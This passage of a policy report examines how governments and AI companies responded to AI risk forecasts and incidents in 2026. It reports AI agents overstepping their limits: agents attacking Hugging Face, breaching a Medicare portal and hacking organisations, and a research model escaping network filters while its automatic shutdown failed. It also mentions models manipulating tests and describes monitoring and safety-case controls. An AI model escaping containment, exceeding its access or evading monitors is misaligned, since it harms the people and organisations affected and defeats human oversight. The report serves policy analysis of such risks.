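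Some readers were encouraged that a vice president would even discuss a pause, while others thought the forecasters had failed to persuade him. His later statements support the second view. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he rejected calls to slow AI down and described companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse". Two weeks later he dismissed the danger that forecasters had described, saying that AI would not become like Skynet, the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. But he took seriously a danger that companies had demonstrated, warning that the most advanced models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026).

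On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). To show what automated research might look like, he cited a July incident in which about a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data.

Officials may also believe more than they admit. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) borrows the scenario's name but is about cyberattacks. VandeHei and Allen spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, who all expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. The reporters say they are passing on what these people will not say in public. If so, the lack of public references to forecasts is weaker evidence that officials ignore them than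 it appears.

The same column gives a rare example of an institution using a probability. Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, says it is managing money on the assumption that there is a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. Bridgewater made this estimate itself rather than taking it from a crowd. A probability is clearly useful to an investor, who has to decide every day how much risk to hold.

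### What officials expect

The best evidence of what officials think is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, questioned 111 national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most (87%) worked or had worked for the US government, typically for ten years.

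Most respondents expected AI roughly equivalent to AGI by 2032, much earlier than LEAP's median forecast of 2050, though the definitions differ. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

The respondents may have had different events in mind. If a brief escape counts, OpenAI disclosed one, the Hugging Face attack, six days after the survey closed. If only a permanent loss of control counts, 33% is remarkable. The sample also leans towards people who already think about the subject, since more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, campaigns for stricter control of AI.

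In answer to the most useful question, respondents gave the largest risk of an AI-caused catastrophe they would accept to keep pursuing AI leadership. Officials almost never state such a decision threshold. Of the respondents who also estimated the risk, 61% put it at or above their threshold. By their own figures, those who put it above should want their government to change course.

They disagreed on how to regulate AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, about a quarter wanted federal rules covering every sector, 31% preferred separate rules for each sector and 36% wanted a mixture. They also told the researchers that no institution had a way to act on a warning sign that AI was escaping control. In their foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, write that reaching the right verdict has been "insufficient to galvanize progress". The participants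 had made a forecast themselves, but they had no agreed response to it, and many no longer held office.

### What governments did in 2026

| Date | Action | What came before it | What probably moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | California's law on advanced AI takes effect | Years of debate about future risks | General expectation of harm |
| 12 June | US suspends foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | Their release, and evidence of hacking ability | Demonstration |
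| July | Illinois passes a law requiring yearly audits | Similar laws in other states | General expectation of harm |
| August | A House subcommittee and state attorneys general question OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Incident |
| September to November | Australia plans tighter AI rules | News of a breach of a Medicare portal | Incident |
| 29 September | White House signs an accord with AI companies | Incidents, resignations and worried voters | Public pressure |
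| 2 December | National Security Agency urges faster change of encryption | AI companies report weaknesses in current methods | Demonstration |
| 3 December | White House sets deadlines under the accord | The accord | Public pressure |
| By 4 December | Three major proposals in Congress, none passed | Incidents and public pressure | No action yet |

The last column is a judgment, least certain for the June directive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that a version of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Barring foreigners makes sense if the government feared that rivals would use this ability. But the LEAP report does not give the government's reasons, and export controls can also serve commercial aims.

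Australia is a much clearer case. An OpenAI agent got into a government Medicare portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". This small breach led the government to plan a crackdown on AI, which years of general warnings had not done.

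Public opinion seems to have mattered most for the White House accord. On 14 September, President Trump called recent concerns about AI risk a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*). Two days later, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of poll respondents saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* then found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Trump signed the accord on 29 September. No new forecast explains such a quick change, and he may not have changed his mind about the risk.

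The accord is voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration for working with companies instead of regulating them. The executive order signed that day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In December, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

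The White House also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). US intelligence insiders most often suggested his office as a home for crowd forecasts. The office now has a duty to follow AI, but there is no sign that it has asked anyone for a forecast.

State laws are the closest governments have come to acting on a prediction. California's, which was in force before any of the incidents of 2026, requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*,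 2026). The legislators who passed these laws didn't need a probability to expect AI to become more dangerous.

The three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect 18 months after it passed. That could be too late to affect the models it was written for, by the "AI 2027" team's estimate.

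The encryption advice shows how fast a government can move when the evidence is specific. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet, and they told the US government before announcing them on 5 December. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. British officials confirmed the discovery was valid, so governments did not have to decide how far to trust a forecaster.

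The agency also had a precaution ready, because American standards officials had begun work on the newer methods in 2016. They did so because researchers expected quantum computers to break the old ones some day. Governments had acted on this forecast years in advance, and their preparations turned out to help against a different threat. A specific office could work out from the forecast what to build, which is not true of most forecasts about AI.

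Forecasts may have had effects that this chronology misses. An official who has read "AI 2027" may take an escaped AI agent more seriously than one who has not, and a staff member who had thought about AI risk may have already had a bill drafted. Nobody has interviewed the people behind the actions of 2026 as Samotin and colleagues interviewed intelligence officials, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

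### Did officials wait too long?

Officials had some good reasons to wait. Credible forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will match experts, and no one has been able to tell from short-term accuracy whose warnings about catastrophe deserve trust. Forecasters have also expected too much of AI, overestimating how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with its help. Companies that ask for regulation may want rules that burden their smaller rivals, which is roughly what Vance meant by a Trojan horse.

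Precautions can also do harm. VandeHei and Allen report that organisations trying to secure their systems against future attacks seem to have caused most of the large outages in November, including one that grounded flights. New evidence about AI also arrives quickly, so an official who waits six months will know much more.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, so a low probability from a panel should reassure officials less than the panel intended. Laws and audits also take a year or more to start working, so a government that waits for a serious incident before beginning on them will face the next one, and possibly several more, without them in place.

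The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complains that barely anyone treated the Hugging Face attack as a scandal. That was a little unfair, since members of Congress and state attorneys general had demanded answers from OpenAI within two weeks. But those demands gave the government no new power to prevent another such attack.

Whether officials should act on a forecast depends on the precaution. Stopping AI development would be very expensive, so only a high probability of danger would justify it, and an official who doubts the forecasters can reasonably hold back. Requiring companies to report incidents and paying for a government team that can test models would cost far less, and both would produce the evidence that cautious officials say they are waiting for. Incident reports would also help governments respond sooner. Australia's government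 could not respond to the Medicare breach in June, July or August because nobody had told it.

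## How AI companies respond to forecasts and internal warnings

AI companies usually learn about a dangerous ability before any government does, because they test models that nobody outside has seen. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back or paused work on some of their most capable models, but only after a demonstration, a test result or an incident. Forecasts have mostly led them to prepare safeguards early. The companies' own staff made those forecasts and didn't publish probabilities, so nobody outside can score them.

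### What triggers a safeguard

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and new laws increasingly use these documents to hold the companies to account. The table summarises the main rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

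| Company | Trigger | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" capability | Safeguards before release | Tests |
| OpenAI | A model reaches "Critical" capability | Safeguards during development too | Tests |
| Anthropic | AI can replace its researchers, or doubles the speed of AI progress | Tighter security, closer monitoring and a published risk report with outside review | Tests or a forecast |
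| Anthropic | It has a very capable model and no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained | A forecast about rivals |
| Google DeepMind | An early-warning test suggests that a model is nearing a dangerous level | A plan for safeguards | Tests with a safety margin |

Anthropic's rule on automated research makes the clearest use of a forecast. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, bigger computers and better algorithms are together worth a ninefold increase in computing power in a normal year, and an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year at double speed.

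The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act before the acceleration happens, but the company doesn't state how likely the acceleration must be. One executive could take "expect" to mean 51% and another 90%. Readers of US intelligence reports similarly took "likely" to mean different probabilities.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a more demanding rule. It called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power became dangerous. A year later, in a review still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some tests had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much further work would improve its models, but noted that it might need numerical predictions later.

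OpenAI has sometimes prepared for a level of risk without having to predict when its models would reach it. In December 2025 it began planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short notice for Bloomberg Government. A company that makes this assumption may build some safeguards too early, but a surprising test result is less likely to catch it unprepared.

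There is no public record of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind publishing probabilities for when their models will cross a threshold and later scoring those forecasts. Google has run prediction markets among its employees for years, but it has not published such a record either. Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its progress on them, and in April 2026 it reported that it had met two. These goals concern work the company controls, so meeting them is not evidence that its staff can predict what the next model will do.

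### Forecasts of automated AI research

AI that could do AI research might improve so quickly that safeguards for one model would be out of date before the company had finished them. In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey in which they asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI would, at some point before 2029, advance at three times its recent speed, so that two years brought as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

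The survey measured progress in "effective compute", the computing power that older algorithms would need to match a newer model. If a company doubles its computing power and its new algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

| Chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
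| If AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the disagreement, so month-long research projects are a promising test for a safety framework. Suppose a company thinks an expensive precaution is worthwhile once the chance of a threefold acceleration passes 10%. It would act at once if it trusted the experts, but would wait until AI passed the test if it trusted the superforecasters. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on day-long tasks, since many expected that to happen by 2027 anyway.

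The two groups disagreed far more about what a threefold acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year. Supposing that AI progress had accelerated, the median expert gave each event at least an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. With so few participants, replacing one or two could have changed the medians a good deal.

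LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel, covered the subject in late 2025, but mostly through indirect signs such as programming scores, hiring and data centres. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three. The jump was therefore less impressive than the percentages suggest, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

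Even a company with all the data can struggle to tell whether AI is speeding up its research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

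Both statements could be true if AI is doing much of the work while research gets harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Alternatively, the lab may have seen new evidence in November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting its products. Outsiders would need the lab's own data to know which explanation is right.

The difference matters under a rule like Anthropic's. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet its acceleration test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue rather than speed up. That is fair, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the test. The other part of the rule would apply only once AI could replace the entire research staff.

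Anthropic had already found it hard to judge a less demanding threshold, which was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, without waiting for a clear result.

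### What made the companies hold back

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model had demonstrated skill at finding software flaws. The company first gave it to selected partners, who could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking ability, which suggests that its leaders used their judgment instead of following a rule. By June the company had released a later version, Mythos 5.

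OpenAI's pauses involved models that its own staff were using or training. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on a problem for a long time. Staff saw "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations" and paused access until they had added new tests and monitoring.

Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company also concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model, Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives these two developments as the company's main reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns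 from rewards for its performance, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released it with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The release was less hasty than it looks, because OpenAI had already been treating Astra as possibly Critical for almost four weeks, and its framework requires safeguards at that level but does not forbid release.

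The second pause came after a research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

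OpenAI already had a "safety case" for this training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the training was safe enough. The company wrote that the argument had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It had also assumed, correctly, that monitoring would detect an escape. A safety case therefore contains forecasts, and OpenAI could learn from this one because it had written them down.

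OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases, of the standard used in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's most advanced training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model also had to pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

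In August, Anthropic claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). TechSpot reports that by late September the company had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

### The case for measuring instead of predicting

The companies have good reasons to prefer measurements to forecasts. A test examines an existing model rather than one that nobody has built, and outside panels' forecasts have often been wrong by years. Precautions also add expense and delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and its security changes delayed research. The company also argues that some failures appear only when people use a model, so it prefers to release models gradually and learn from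 each release.

But its pauses show the limits of this approach. The long-running model failed in ways the tests had missed, and the September escape happened during training, so a test before release would have come too late. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Blanchette and Vaast (2026) argue in *Cyber attacks?* that companies should try to imagine unlikely but severe failures in advance instead of patching each one after it happens.

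Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits for a test result before starting work may have to delay the model or use it without protection. It can avoid this by using a forecast to decide when to start building and a test to decide when the safeguard is required, roughly as both companies did with biological safeguards in 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI cited that experience as its template for handling Astra.

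### Warnings from people who resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who could see the danger kept working because they believed a competitor would otherwise move faster, he argued. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

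Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also believed that the company was trying its best and that current models were low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

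David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). It had paused twice in two months, but both pauses came after one of its models had escaped, so they are a weak answer to someone who thinks the company should have prevented the escapes.

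These warnings are not crowd forecasts, since Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate and two resignations don't show what most employees think. The concern of the two men who resigned is more credible because they had inside knowledge that outside forecasters lack and gave up their jobs. But neither is known to have made a specific prediction that managers rejected and that later came true. The public record therefore shows that some well-informed staff thought the response fell far short of the danger, but not whether executives ignored good forecasts.

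Hubinger's reply also rules out the explanation that the companies carry on because nobody senior accepts the warning. Hubinger, a senior person at Anthropic, accepted it in public, and the company continued to build more capable models.

### Rivals and revenue

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and declined to commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. OpenAI similarly reserves the right, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, to relax its requirements if a rival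 releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. How much this weakens the case for pausing depends on how much risk a pause would remove. If a precaution removes only a fraction *e* of the expected loss, the decision threshold rises from C/L to

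C/(e × L)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause would do a thousandth as much harm as the catastrophe and would reduce the risk by only a twentieth, because rivals would carry on. A pause is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.001/0.05, or 2%. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times that. Someone who accepted his estimate but opposed a pause would need to think that a pause would do far more harm than this, or that it would barely reduce the risk or even increase it.

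Anthropic makes the last of these arguments, writing that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe". This is a conditional forecast, but the policy gives no probability of a catastrophe if Anthropic pauses or if it continues. The policy requires both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead.

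The argument also favours Anthropic's business. In September 2026 the company was earning about $1.25 billion a week. Pausing training would not stop sales of existing models, but customers might leave if a rival's next model were much better. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe that continuing is safer, but they also have a large financial incentive to believe it.

Companies could avoid falling behind competitors by slowing down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. TechSpot reports that their position has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. A government could remove that obstacle by ordering the slowdown.

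### What auditors and whistleblowers can change

Secrecy makes it hard to apply even Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead. The promise takes effect only if there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Rivals don't publish what models they are training, so Anthropic could be well ahead without knowing it. Outside forecasters have even less information. According to Axios, Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", but a forecaster can't turn that into a useful probability without knowing what the models did.

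Current reporting rules only partly fill the gap. In May 2026, OpenAI published a legal compliance document that covers some cases in which a model is used only inside the company and the risk comes from evading oversight. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already discussed. It also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version left out something important.

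In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards. The terms cover secure on-site access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. This access could let the assessors settle factual disputes that outsiders without it cannot, such as whether monitoring covers every training run.

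Outside reviewers may still arrive too late to influence a decision. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive the report around the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment. They can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but explicitly does not assess whether the results were good. Tetlock and Mellers warned that an intelligence analyst could pass this kind of check for years while forecasting badly.

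An auditor hired under the Illinois law or the White House accord could also score a company's internal forecasts without exposing trade secrets. Before each training run, the company would give the auditor its probabilities that the model would cross each threshold, and the auditor would publish the scores after release.

Whistleblower protections help when a company breaks its own rules. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and sends its board quarterly updates on the reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. California's law on advanced AI adds legal protection for whistleblowers.

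None of this would have resolved Coxon's complaint that Anthropic's policy was inadequate. He did not accuse the company of violating the policy, so an investigation into compliance could have found nothing wrong. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them.
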